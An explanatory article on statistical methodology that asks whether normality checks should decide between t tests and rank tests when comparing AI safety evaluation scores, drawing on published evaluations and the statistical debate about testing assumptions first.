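# Are normality checks worth doing before comparing AI safety evaluation scores?

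## What is compared, and how the check-then-test routine works

A normality check tests whether a set of numbers could plausibly have come from a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve that many classical statistical methods assume. Researchers in medicine and biology often run this check before comparing two groups, then use the result to choose which comparison test to run. Some language model researchers now do the same.

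AI safety evaluations often call for comparisons of this sort. An evaluator gives two AI models the same set of prompts or tasks, grades the outputs for harm, and then has to judge whether the difference between the two scores is real or due to chance. Whether a normality check helps with that judgment depends a good deal on the type of score.

### Three kinds of safety score

The simplest score is a failure rate. A grader marks each output as harmful or acceptable under the evaluation's rules, and the failure rate is the probability that an output is marked harmful. Developers often publish the complement, the harmless response rate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a system card (a report on a model's safety and capabilities) that gave a harmless response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, on single harmful requests without a system prompt. That is a failure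 rate of about 5.3%. On child safety requests, the harmless response rate was 99.90%, and three earlier Claude models scored 100%.

A severity score grades how bad an output is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *StrongREJECT*, a judge model that grades a model's answer to a harmful request from 1 (the answer refuses or fails to assist) to 5 (it gives the maximum possible assistance). Anthropic's system card also has graded scores. An investigator model probes the model under study in simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, each with a maximum of 10. Anthropic then averages each dimension over about 4,100 investigations.

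Other evaluations report one number per run, where a run is one complete pass through the test set. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times and recorded the share solved each time, which reduced 5,000 yes-or-no outcomes to ten percentages. Their test measures capability, but safety researchers build scores the same way. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports the rate of harmful compliance on the same 50 requests in each of three runs, and the mean of those rates. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), each run yields a safety score from 0 to 100. For the safer models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs typically differed from it by 0.9 points.

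### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 500 prompts, once each, to two models. Model A fails on 1 prompt and model B fails on 7. If a failure is scored 1 and an acceptable output 0, A's scores are 499 zeros and one 1, and B's are 493 zeros and seven 1s. The scores are paired because each prompt has one score for each model. The totals don't show whether A's failure was on one of the seven prompts that B failed. If it was, the models' scores differ on six prompts; if not, they differ on eight.

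Each list is a *sample*, a limited set of observations from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation's questions as random draws from a large unseen stock of possible questions, and most of the statistics below need a similar assumption. The *mean* is the ordinary average. With zeros and ones, it equals the share of failures, here 0.002 for A and 0.014 for B. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

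The *estimand* is the quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate. In the example, the natural estimand is the difference between the two models' failure rates over all prompts of this type. For severity scores, it could be the difference in mean severity or in a high quantile, such as the level that only one output in a thousand exceeds. The choice can change which model looks safer, because a model with lower mean severity than another can still have a higher value at that quantile.

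The choice of unit also affects what is being estimated. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Three runs over the same 50 requests differ only because of randomness in the answers, so the spread among their three percentages doesn't show how the model would do on 50 new requests, however close to normal those percentages are.

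A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, and produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as far from that hypothesis as the observed data if the hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. The *Type I error rate* is how often a test reports a difference when there is none, and with that threshold it should be 5%. *Power* is how often the test detects a difference that exists. *Coverage* is how often the intervals built by a method contain the true value, which should be 95% of the time for 95% intervals. A single interval can't show that a method's coverage is only 80%, so statisticians have to check coverage by theory or simulation.

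### The two-stage procedure

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, describe the routine as widely accepted in medical research. For two separate groups it runs as follows:

1. Apply the Shapiro-Wilk test, the usual normality check, to each sample. Its null hypothesis is that the sample came from a normal distribution.
2. If both p-values are above 0.05, count the data as normal and compare the groups with a t test.
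3. If either p-value is below 0.05, compare the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test.
4. Judge the resulting p-value against 0.05, as if the choice of test had been fixed from the start.

The routine uses the same observations for the check and the comparison. Rochon and colleagues also study a variant that subtracts each group's mean from its values and checks all these residuals together. Checking the pooled raw values would be a mistake, because two normal groups with different means can form a distribution with two peaks. *Testing for normality in regression models* also treats checking raw data instead of residuals as a misuse. For paired data, the analyst checks the differences within pairs, then chooses between the paired t test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Freidlin and colleagues, whom Rochon and colleagues quote, called this "a natural adaptive procedure".

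Laboratory science still uses the check-then-test routine. *Cortical Bone Loss and Fragility in a 2-Month Triple Transgenic Mouse Model* used the Shapiro-Wilk normality test at the 5% level, then a t test for measurements that passed and Mann-Whitney for those that failed. *nchellwig at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis with language models, applied the same rule to five scores per condition, each from a run with a different random seed, or starting point.

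The Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W, measures how well the sorted sample lines up with the positions that sorted draws from a normal distribution would take on average:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, x̄ is the mean, and the weights aᵢ come from those expected positions. W is near 1 for a sample that looks normal, and a low W produces a small p-value. If all values are identical, the denominator is zero and W is undefined. This happens when a model passes every prompt in a yes-or-no safety test.

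The t test divides the difference between two means by an estimate of its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary from sample to sample:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and s is a standard deviation estimated from both groups. Welch's version lets the groups have different variances. The paired version divides the mean of the paired differences by their standard deviation over √n.

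Rank tests replace the scores by their order. The Mann-Whitney test sorts both groups into one list and compares their ranks. The signed-rank test sorts the paired differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) gives an example in which the differences −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 get the ranks 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so the positive ranks add up to 6.5. If the largest difference were 80 instead of 0.8, the sum would stay the same. This makes rank tests attractive when there are extreme values, but it also changes what the comparison measures.

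Analysts check normality first because the textbook derivation of the t test assumes normal data. Under that assumption (with equal variances, for two groups), the statistic follows a known curve exactly. If the assumption fails, the analyst may be reading the p-value off the wrong curve. Analysts who check are also following published guidance. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 10 offered tables or decision trees for choosing a test, most of which contrasted tests that assume normality with tests that supposedly do not. Rochon and colleagues recount that reviewers of medical journals have criticised authors for leaving assumptions unchecked. Under ICH E3, a guideline for reports on clinical trials, researchers are expected to show that their data met the crucial assumptions.

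### Normal scores and nearly normal means

The first problem is identifying what has to be normal. The central limit theorem says that the mean of n independent draws from the same distribution becomes approximately normal as n grows, whatever the shape of that distribution, provided its variance σ² is finite and not zero. The variance of the mean is σ²/n. Miller uses this result to build error bars for evaluations. The standard error of a failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate in place of p, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

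The central limit theorem applies to the mean of the scores, not to single scores. Yes-or-no outcomes are all zeros and ones however many there are, so they are plainly not normal, but their mean can be nearly normal. A normality check on the scores addresses whether the scores themselves are normal, while in samples that are not tiny, the t test depends on something close to the mean being nearly normal. Only 2 of Urbano's 25 textbooks placed the normality assumption on the mean.

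Urbano also showed the difference by simulation, drawing a million samples at sizes 5, 10 and 50 from each of four distributions: one lopsided, one with frequent extreme values, one limited to a few discrete values and one with several peaks. Urbano computed the t statistic for every sample. At moderate sample sizes, the t statistics were distributed nearly as they would be for normal data. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same reasoning to justify ranking models with a paired t test, because accuracy is an average of binary scores.

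That reasoning can break down when failures are rare, even if n is large, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends roughly on the expected number of failures, not just the number of prompts. For a failure rate measured on n prompts, with true rate p, the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness, zero for a symmetric curve) is (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)). With 500 prompts and a true rate of 5%, the skewness is about 0.18, and the normal curve is a fair approximation. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 0.2%, or one in 500, the skewness is about 1.0. About 37% of such evaluations would record no failures, and a bell curve centred on the true rate would put a sizeable share of its area below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate.

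The claim that safety data are "always non-Gaussian" (not normally distributed) is therefore correct for single yes-or-no outcomes but wrong as a general rule. Such an outcome can't be normal because it takes only two values, and a normal variable can take any value on a continuous scale. A Shapiro-Wilk test would reject normality for model A's 499 zeros and single 1 by a huge margin, but the evaluator already knows that they aren't normal.

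Run-level scores, by contrast, can be close to normally distributed. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks in its ten runs. Each percentage averages 500 outcomes at a moderate success rate, so if those outcomes are roughly independent, there is good reason to expect an approximate bell curve. (The tasks differ in difficulty, but versions of the central limit theorem allow for that.) If the agent had failed only about one task in 500, most of its run scores would have been 100% or 99.8%, and there would be no good reason to expect a bell curve.

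Another concern with severity scores is heavy tails, meaning extreme values common enough to dominate the mean or make the variance infinite. Scores on a 1-to-5 scale cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because none can exceed 5. Their variance is at most 4, which occurs when half the scores are 1 and half are 5. The central limit theorem therefore applies to independent scores on such a scale, though it may take a great many scores for their mean to be approximately normal.

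Some of the confusion arises because people also use "heavy-tailed" loosely to mean high kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, large deviations contribute to the variance. A yes-or-no outcome with a failure rate of one in 500 has an excess kurtosis of about 495, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, even though it takes only two values and so has no real tail. The mean of bounded scores can also depend heavily on a single case. If 499 answers get the minimum score of 1 and one gets a 5, the mean is 1.008, and that one answer accounts for the entire 0.008 above the minimum.

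The harm that a score stands for, such as money lost or people hurt, can have a heavy tail in the strict sense if it has no practical ceiling. The 1-to-5 scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures how fully an answer assists with the request, so complete instructions for shoplifting and for releasing a pathogen would both get a 5.

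## What published AI evaluations do

Researchers who evaluate language models have no common rule for choosing a statistical test. Of five recent studies, two ran a Shapiro-Wilk test and switched to rank tests when the data failed it, and a third ran it to support a sample-size calculation. The other two used rank tests without reporting a formal normality check. Only one of the five scored harmful outputs, but the rest have the kinds of data that safety evaluations produce, such as ratings on a short scale and percentages from whole runs.

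### Switching to rank tests after a failed check

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) examined whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemn people for reasoning that the models use themselves. In the first pilot study, the models read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that a "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Each model answered 210 times. The comparison group was 199 people from an earlier experiment.

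Vitali and Banaji had preregistered t tests, but Shapiro-Wilk tests rejected normality in all three groups (W = 0.839 for the people, 0.624 for GPT-4o and 0.042 for Claude), so they made rank tests their primary analysis and reported the t tests alongside.

The figure of 0.042 contains very little information, because Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four items in 209 of its 210 answers. When all but one of the values in a sample are identical, W depends only on the sample size, however far away the odd value lies. For 210 values, it is 0.042. The same figure appears elsewhere in the supplement where 209 of 210 answers agree, for example in one set of GPT-4o's estimates of how often nurses perform surgery. A count of the identical answers would be just as informative.

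The main conclusions were the same with either kind of test. Both kinds showed that the two models rated Person X far below the midpoint of the scale (Claude's t statistic was 2,519). All 21 comparisons that Vitali and Banaji checked both ways in the second pilot study led to the same conclusion, as did all 12 in the third.

One comparison in the first pilot study did change with the choice of test. GPT-4o judged Person X significantly more harshly than people did by the t test (p < 0.001) but not by the Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.488). GPT-4o's mean rating was lower than the human mean (1.81 against 2.28), but its median was higher (2.00 against 1.75). More than a quarter of the people gave the lowest rating throughout, while others gave much higher ratings that raised the human mean. In a random pair of one GPT-4o rating and one human rating, GPT-4o's is higher about 48% of the time, counting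 ties as half, so the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings, detects almost no difference.

Vitali and Banaji attribute the disagreement to GPT-4o's narrow spread, which they think inflated the t statistic, and they lean towards the rank test because the data had failed the normality check. The published figures don't support that explanation. Nearly all the uncertainty in the difference between the means comes from the human ratings, whose standard deviation was 1.41, against 0.33 for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's ratings had been as spread out as the human ones, the t statistic would have fallen from about 4.5 to about 3.4, still well past the usual threshold. There is good evidence that the means differ, but a Shapiro-Wilk test can't settle whether the mean is the right thing to compare.

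More verdicts changed in the first main study, where models and people estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, before and after learning who had performed surgery. Vitali and Banaji write in the main text that both analyses led to the same outcomes, but their supplement shows that some of the finer comparisons did not. They ran 21 comparisons with both a t test and a rank test, on accuracy, on the gender of the person in the scenario and on differences between models and people. In five of these, only one test was significant at the 0.05 level, the rank test in three and the t test in two. They acknowledge four of the five. The other is the comparison between GPT-4o and people on the initial estimate, where the t test gave p = 0.003 and the Mann-Whitney test gave p = 0.582.

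To study several factors at once, Vitali and Banaji fell back on an aligned rank transform, which removes the effects not under study and then ranks what remains. Many identical answers can make this method unreliable. Its diagnostics suggested that it might not suit the data, and Vitali and Banaji advise caution in interpreting the results.

In a game in which the models could share up to 30 cents with Person X, Claude gave nothing in all 210 trials where X had called the man more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents in all 210 trials where X had called the two equally likely. The amounts did not vary within either condition, so neither a t test nor a Mann-Whitney test made sense. Vitali and Banaji therefore described the amounts and added only a chi-square test, which compares how many answers fall into each category (p < 0.001).

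The choice of scenario was a larger source of uncertainty, and neither kind of test could measure it from the first pilot study's data. All the answers in that study concern one scenario, about a doctor, with the man and the woman presented in either order. When the second pilot study changed the profession, GPT-4o's mean rating rose from 1.81 to 2.85 for a butcher, 2.50 for a firefighter and 3.58 for a construction worker.

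### A rank test for paired cases

In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 70 real outpatient cases and had doctors grade the answers. The Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for the scores, so they compared the models with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney test.

They used Welch's t test for the 3,661 multiple-choice questions in the same benchmark. The test compares averages over thousands of answers, and those averages can be close to normal even though right-or-wrong answers are further from normal than graded case scores.

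On the clinical cases, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81.80 and Gemini-1.5-pro 76.46 (p = 0.046). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 72.79 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 68.63 (p = 0.010). The standard deviations were between 16 and just over 20 points. A two-sided Welch's t test on these figures gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.14. The published values may be one-sided, because the reported p-value for one of the multiple-choice comparisons, 0.0043, matches a one-sided test. A one-sided Welch's test would halve 0.09 and 0.14, which would bring only the first below 0.05. The significance of at least one of the two differences therefore depends on the choice of test.

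However, neither the Mann-Whitney test nor Welch's t test suits this design, because both treat the scores as separate groups. The scores are paired, since every model answered the same 70 cases. Li and colleagues picked cases that varied widely in disease and difficulty, and they note that this made scores fluctuate a good deal from case to case. A paired test compares two models case by case, which removes the part of this fluctuation that the models share. For example, if the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-1.5-pro had a correlation of 0.5, a paired t test would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.09.

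Pairing would also mean checking the differences within cases for normality, and these can be distributed quite differently from the scores. Li and colleagues attribute the non-normal scores to the deliberate variety of the cases, and the differences may largely lack that variety. The deliberate selection also raises a more basic problem, because significance tests usually treat the cases as a random sample from a larger population.

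### Rank tests without a formal check

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, graded models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (extremely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful) and compared the scores with the Mann-Whitney test. They justify the test by the type of scale and by the data distribution being "non-parametric", without mentioning a normality test. Strictly, "non-parametric" describes statistical methods, not data. The type of scale is a better reason, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same increase in harm as the step from 4 to 5, and the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores.

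Machado and colleagues state their hypotheses in terms of the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw harmful content from a model, but the Mann-Whitney test does not compare these rates directly. If many answers move from a score of 1 to 2 and all of them still count as safe, the test can give a small p-value while the attack success rate stays the same.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models with a sample of the public. It uses t tests in the main text and Wilcoxon tests in an appendix, and reports that the results do not change. The models rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a moral psychology questionnaire about helping others impartially and harming some people for a greater good. Each model rated every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions,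 giving 540 answers per model.

Reporting both tests, rather than letting a normality check pick one, lets readers see whether the choice matters. But the mean and median can differ widely even when answers lie between 1 and 7, although Marraffini and colleagues explain the tests' agreement by saying that the two are very similar on such a scale. A model that answers 1 in 60% of cases and 7 in the other 40% has a mean of 3.4 and a median of 1. Falcon-40B, one of the models they tested, may have come close to this pattern. Its standard deviations on the two sets of statements were 2.76 and 2.57, and the largest possible value on this scale is about 3.

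They left 5 of the 30 averages (two for each of the 15 models) out of the main results, including Falcon-40B's, because the answers varied too much. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. Leaving these averages out is defensible if the aim is to describe stable moral views, but in a safety evaluation it could hide the most worrying model. A model that sometimes endorses harming innocent people and sometimes rejects it would drop out of the comparison. The exclusion rule probably matters more here than the choice between a t test and a Wilcoxon test.

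Marraffini and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two groups, to check whether the wording of the instructions affected the answers (p = 0.022). They reasoned that whole-number answers whose distribution had several peaks could not be normal, and they reported no formal check. The test also assumes independent answers, which is harder to defend. They collected ten answers per version of the instructions at temperature 0, where, as they note, a model should almost always give the same answer, so each set of ten contains much less information than ten independent answers would.

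The small number of statements is a similar limitation. The 240 answers about causing harm come from only four statements, and repeating those four more often would not show how a model responds to others. To address this, Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 draft new statements, kept 90 after three experts reviewed them, and gave these to nine of the models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than one point between the average answers to the old and new statements. This supports their conclusions better than the Wilcoxon tests do, because it addresses whether the findings extend beyond the original questionnaire.

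### Checking the scores of whole runs

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to 12 groups of ten run scores each. The scores had a reasonable chance of being normally distributed, and 11 of the groups passed at the 5% level. The researchers used this result to support a calculation of how many runs are needed to detect an improvement, not to decide which test to use.

The group that failed (W = 0.80, p = 0.016) was the earlier example of scores that should be roughly normal, with runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Its lowest run was 2.6 points below the mean and its highest was only 1.0 point above. But one failure in 12 is weak evidence against normality. If all 12 groups had come from normal distributions and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 46%. Bjarnason and colleagues remark that this group also had the smallest variance,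 but their table gives a smaller standard deviation for another agent that passed (0.7 points against 1.0).

The 11 passes are weak evidence too. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that the test has limited power with ten runs, so passing it does not confirm exact normality. They conclude only that the results are consistent with a normal approximation good enough for their purpose. A better reason to accept the approximation is that each score is an average.

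Their formula for the number of runs per agent is

n ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the improvement to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was the median in the study, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

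The formula also assumes that researchers know σ. When the number of runs is very small, this assumption matters more than a modest departure from normality. For an improvement of 5 points, the formula gives 2 runs per agent. But a t test that estimates σ from two runs per agent needs a t statistic above 4.30 rather than 1.96. Its power would be only about 45% even with perfectly normal scores, so a Shapiro-Wilk test would not reveal the problem.

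### How developers report safety results

When a developer publishes a failure rate with a margin of error, no one has to choose between a t test and a rank test. Readers need to know the number of trials and what the margin represents. For example, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% plus or minus 0.73 points for Claude Fable 5.1. That margin corresponds to about 3,600 independent requests if it is half the width of a 95% interval, but only about 950 if it is one standard error.

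Sample size also determines what readers can conclude from comparisons between models. Suppose three models behave unsafely in 3.0%, 3.2% and 40% of test scenarios.

The gap between 40% and 3.0% would be clear with only 100 scenarios per model. An evaluator would need about 118,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3.0% and 3.2%, if the two sets of outcomes are treated as separate samples. With a few hundred or a few thousand scenarios, 3.0% and 3.2% are best read as a tie.

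Guidance for researchers focuses on error bars. In 2024, Miller recommended reporting a standard error, based on the central limit theorem, with every score, although Bowyer and colleagues later disputed this method for small test sets. When questions are related, such as several about one passage, Miller advised adjusting the standard errors for the grouping. Miller also advised using power calculations to plan how many questions to ask, and comparing two models through their differences on each question. The clinical comparisons by Li and colleagues lacked this pairing, and the grouping adjustment would suit the repeated answers in the Greatest Good Benchmark. Neither pairing nor the grouping adjustment requires a normality check on individual scores.

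The paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, mentions normality in its guidance on error bars. Authors should state the assumptions behind their error bars, such as normally distributed errors, and whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. If they have not verified that the errors are normal, they should preferably report a "2-sigma" error bar, which extends two standard deviations or standard errors to each side, rather than claim a 96% confidence interval.

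An author could misread this wording as a reason to run a Shapiro-Wilk test on the raw outcomes, but an error bar for a failure rate depends on how the rate itself would vary from sample to sample. The checklist's warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates, is more directly useful for safety work. With one failure in 1,000 requests, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.1% to 0.3%, so an evaluator can see that the interval is wrong without running a normality test.

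### How common the routine is

A handful of studies can't show how often AI researchers use a normality check to choose their significance test. The closest thing to a survey is a count by Machado and colleagues, who examined 40 papers on the safety evaluation of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the reported attack success rate in more depth. That figure overstates the use of significance tests, because it includes measures of classification accuracy such as precision and recall. Methods that account for variability in attack success rates were rarer still.

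Machado and colleagues did not count normality checks. But if only four of the 40 papers included any statistical analysis of their attack success rates, at most four can have used the two-stage procedure on them. The more common weakness in those 40 papers was reporting a rate without statistical analysis.

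## What theory says about testing assumptions first

Vitali and Banaji, like Li and colleagues, let a Shapiro-Wilk test influence which comparison test they relied on. Statisticians have studied this practice since the 1940s. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023) review that research in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?* and find it surprisingly critical of testing assumptions first, which statistics students often learn as good practice.

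### What a pass is worth

Failing to reject normality is good evidence of normality only if the check would probably have rejected data that were not normal. Aris Spanos, an econometrician and one of the firmest defenders of assumption checks, agrees with the critics on this. Spanos (2010) warns that data may pass a check despite violating the assumption because the check had little power to detect the problem, and calls it a fallacy to treat passing the check as confirmation.

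The value of a pass depends on the check's power. In one simulation by Shamsudheen and Hennig, with groups of 20 and 30, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for about 39% of samples from a moderately lopsided distribution. It passed the other 61%, compared with about 95% of normal samples. An analyst who initially thought the two distributions equally likely should still give the lopsided one a probability of about 0.39 after a pass (0.61 / (0.61 + 0.95)).

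Low power would matter less if checks reliably caught harmful departures from assumptions, but Shamsudheen and Hennig know of no general results showing that they do. Passing a normality check also leaves other assumptions untested, including the independence of scores, which both t tests and rank tests require.

### How checking changes the data

A check also changes which samples reach the t test. Checking a true assumption makes it false for the samples that pass, which the statistician Christian Hennig calls the misspecification paradox. Suppose the scores are normal and the check runs at the 5% level. Before the check, there is a 5% probability of drawing a sample that it would reject. Among the samples that pass, that probability is zero, so they no longer follow the original normal distribution.

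This selection can bias the later analysis. According to Shamsudheen and Hennig, T. A. Bancroft was probably the first to show how, in 1944. One problem he studied was a regression in which the analyst drops a variable unless its estimated effect differs significantly from zero. Because the variable is kept only when its estimate is large, the kept estimates are too large on average, and they can distort the estimated effects of other variables.

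When the data are normal, however, the selection does not harm the t test. Spanos points out that a normal sample splits into two independent parts. The first is the sample mean and standard deviation, which contain all the sample's information about the true mean and variance. The second is the studentised residuals, which are each value's distance from the sample mean, divided by the standard deviation. Their distribution does not depend on the true mean or variance.

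The Shapiro-Wilk statistic uses only the residuals, and the t statistic uses only the means and standard deviations. If the scores are normal (with equal variances, for two groups), passing the Shapiro-Wilk check therefore gives no information about the t statistic, so the t test keeps its exact 5% Type I error rate among the samples that pass.

The Type I error rate of the two-stage procedure can still change, because 5% of normal samples fail the check and go to the rank test. With a single check on the pooled residuals, the samples that pass contribute 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75 percentage points, to the overall rate, and the samples that fail can add anything from 0 to 5 points. For normal data, the overall rate is therefore between 4.75% and 9.75%, and in simulations it is usually close to 5%.

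The independence generally disappears when the data are not normal. If the scores come from a distribution with a long upper tail, the samples that look most normal tend to have few values from the tail, so their means tend to be too low. We can therefore rely on independence to keep the check from distorting the t test only when the data are normal, and in that case the check was unnecessary.

### What Spanos and Mayo defend

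Spanos (2023) traces the demand for checking assumptions to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1922 called for "a rigorous and objective test" of whether an assumed population represents the facts. Spanos has often argued for such checks with the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Methodology in Practice*, Mayo and Spanos (2004) observed that software had made statistical methods much easier to apply, but users paid no more attention to the assumptions than before.

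A false assumption can make a test badly misleading. *Modeling vs. Inference in frequentist statistics* (Spanos, 2021) describes a test of a mean on 100 observations, each of which has a correlation of 0.6 with the one before. The test's nominal Type I error rate is 5%, but its actual rate is 20.7%.

Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, recounts how Spanos used the number of pairs of shoes his grandmother owned to predict the population of the United States over 35 years. An ordinary regression suggested a relationship, but checks revealed trends in the data and dependence between successive years. Once the model allowed for both, the number of shoes no longer significantly predicted population (p = 0.823). Of the three types of assumption that Spanos examined, only normality held.

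Spanos rejects the charge that checking a test's assumptions biases the test. A check is used to judge whether the data could be a typical product of the assumed model, while the main test is used to draw conclusions about the value of a parameter, taking the model as given. Spanos therefore objects to treating the two as one procedure with one error rate, as critics do.

Spanos also thinks these critics misdescribe what should happen after a rejection. Rejecting an assumption shows that something is wrong with the model, but not which alternative is right. Spanos calls accepting a particular alternative at that point the fallacy of rejection. The analyst should instead specify a new model and test all of its assumptions before using it.

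Hennig replied, in comments beneath the online post of *Modeling vs. Inference in Frequentist Statistics* (2021), that analysts who run checks do eventually choose a method, and their error rates depend on the whole sequence of steps. Suppose an analyst runs four independent checks at the 5% level on data that meet all four assumptions. At least one check will reject in about 18.5% of cases, and the analyst will then change a model that needed no change. Hennig objects that Spanos never specifies the full sequence, so nobody can calculate how often it goes wrong.

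More checks can't remove all the danger, because some violations can't be detected from the data. In *Testing in models that are not true*, Hennig considers 50 normal observations with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. A t test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 44% of the time, yet such a sample looks just like an uncorrelated one whose mean has shifted slightly. A judge model that happens to score all of one model's outputs a little too leniently would cause the same kind of error in a safety evaluation, and no test on the scores alone would reveal it.

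Hennig has the stronger argument about the two-stage procedure, which is a fixed rule whose error rates can be studied. But Spanos and Mayo do not defend that procedure. Mayo dismisses the search for a "decision routine on automatic pilot". An analyst who goes straight from a failed normality check to a rank test, without checking the rank test's own assumptions, commits what Spanos calls the fallacy of rejection. Mayo adds that the order of the checks matters. Tests of a distribution's shape assume that the observations are independent and share one distribution, so an analyst shouldn't start with normality. Hennig doesn't recommend using the procedure automatically either, and studies it mainly to learn when checks help.

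### When checking first can add power

Most earlier studies looked at data that met the assumption and data that violated it, but always separately. A check is supposed to tell the two apart, so Shamsudheen and Hennig modelled a field in which researchers encounter both. A share λ of the data sets comes from a distribution Pθ that meets the t test's assumptions, and the rest come from a distribution Q that violates them. Every data set contains a real difference to detect. Their Lemma 1, which covers any pair of main tests, makes four assumptions, given here for a t test and a rank test:

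1. On data from Pθ, the t test has more power than the rank test. Δθ is the size of this advantage.
2. On data from Q, the rank test has more power than the t test. ΔQ is the size of this advantage.
3. The check rejects data from Q more often than data from Pθ. The two rejection rates are α* for Q and α for Pθ.
4. Under both distributions, the result of each main test is independent of the result of the check.

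The lemma says that for at least one value of λ, the two-stage procedure has more power than either test used throughout. To see why, compare it with always running the t test. The two-stage procedure gains ΔQ, on average, when it switches to the rank test on data from Q, and loses Δθ when it switches on data from Pθ. Its net gain in power is

(1 − λ)α*ΔQ − λαΔθ

The t test and the rank test have equal power over the whole field when λ = ΔQ/(Δθ + ΔQ). Putting this value into the expression gives the gain over both of them:

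gain = (α* − α) × ΔθΔQ/(Δθ + ΔQ)

The factor α* − α measures how well the check distinguishes the two kinds of data. The remaining factor is always smaller than both Δθ and ΔQ. For example, if the t test has a one-percentage-point advantage in power on normal data, the gain at this value of λ is less than one point, however badly the t test does on the other data.

Shamsudheen and Hennig call the fourth assumption very restrictive, but they show that approximate independence is enough. The lemma covers only power, and a two-stage procedure may gain power partly by raising the Type I error rate. The lemma also shows a gain only for some mixtures of data. If nearly all data sets in a field are normal, for instance, the t test alone does better.

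The lemma also assumes that both tests address the same scientific question. Hennig gives the example of measuring a river's cloudiness, for which the legal limit is 25 units. If 99% of the measurements centre on 25 and 1% are at 1,025, the mean is 35. Whether the river meets the standard depends on whether the peaks are measurement errors or real pollution, which Hennig notes cannot be determined from the data. In a safety evaluation with severity scores, rare extreme outputs may be the main concern. They can also make the scores fail a normality check, and switching to a rank test as a result would then reduce their influence on the comparison.

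### Yes-or-no outcomes

Normality is at least an open question for run-level scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator knows before collecting any data that it is false.

Hennig describes an even simpler check with the same defect. It rejects normality if every value in a sample is rational. Recorded measurements are always rational because people and instruments round them, so the check always correctly rejects normality. It is still useless, because ordinary rounding does not harm the t test. When Hennig rounded samples of 50 normal values to one decimal place, the t test's Type I error rate stayed at 5%.

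The Shapiro-Wilk test behaves in much the same way on yes-or-no data. In a large sample, W reaches a maximum of only about 0.64 (2/π), when half the outputs are failures. It also rejects normality in very small samples. For example, two failures in four prompts give a p-value of about 0.024.

In the running example, model A has 1 failure in 500 prompts and model B has 7. W is about 0.02 for A's scores and 0.09 for B's. A sample of 500 passes at the 5% level only if W is above about 0.994. Because these scores are paired, the routine would check the 500 differences rather than each model's scores. W is about 0.08 if six differences are nonzero and about 0.11 if eight are. The check rejects normality in both cases, so the evaluator uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

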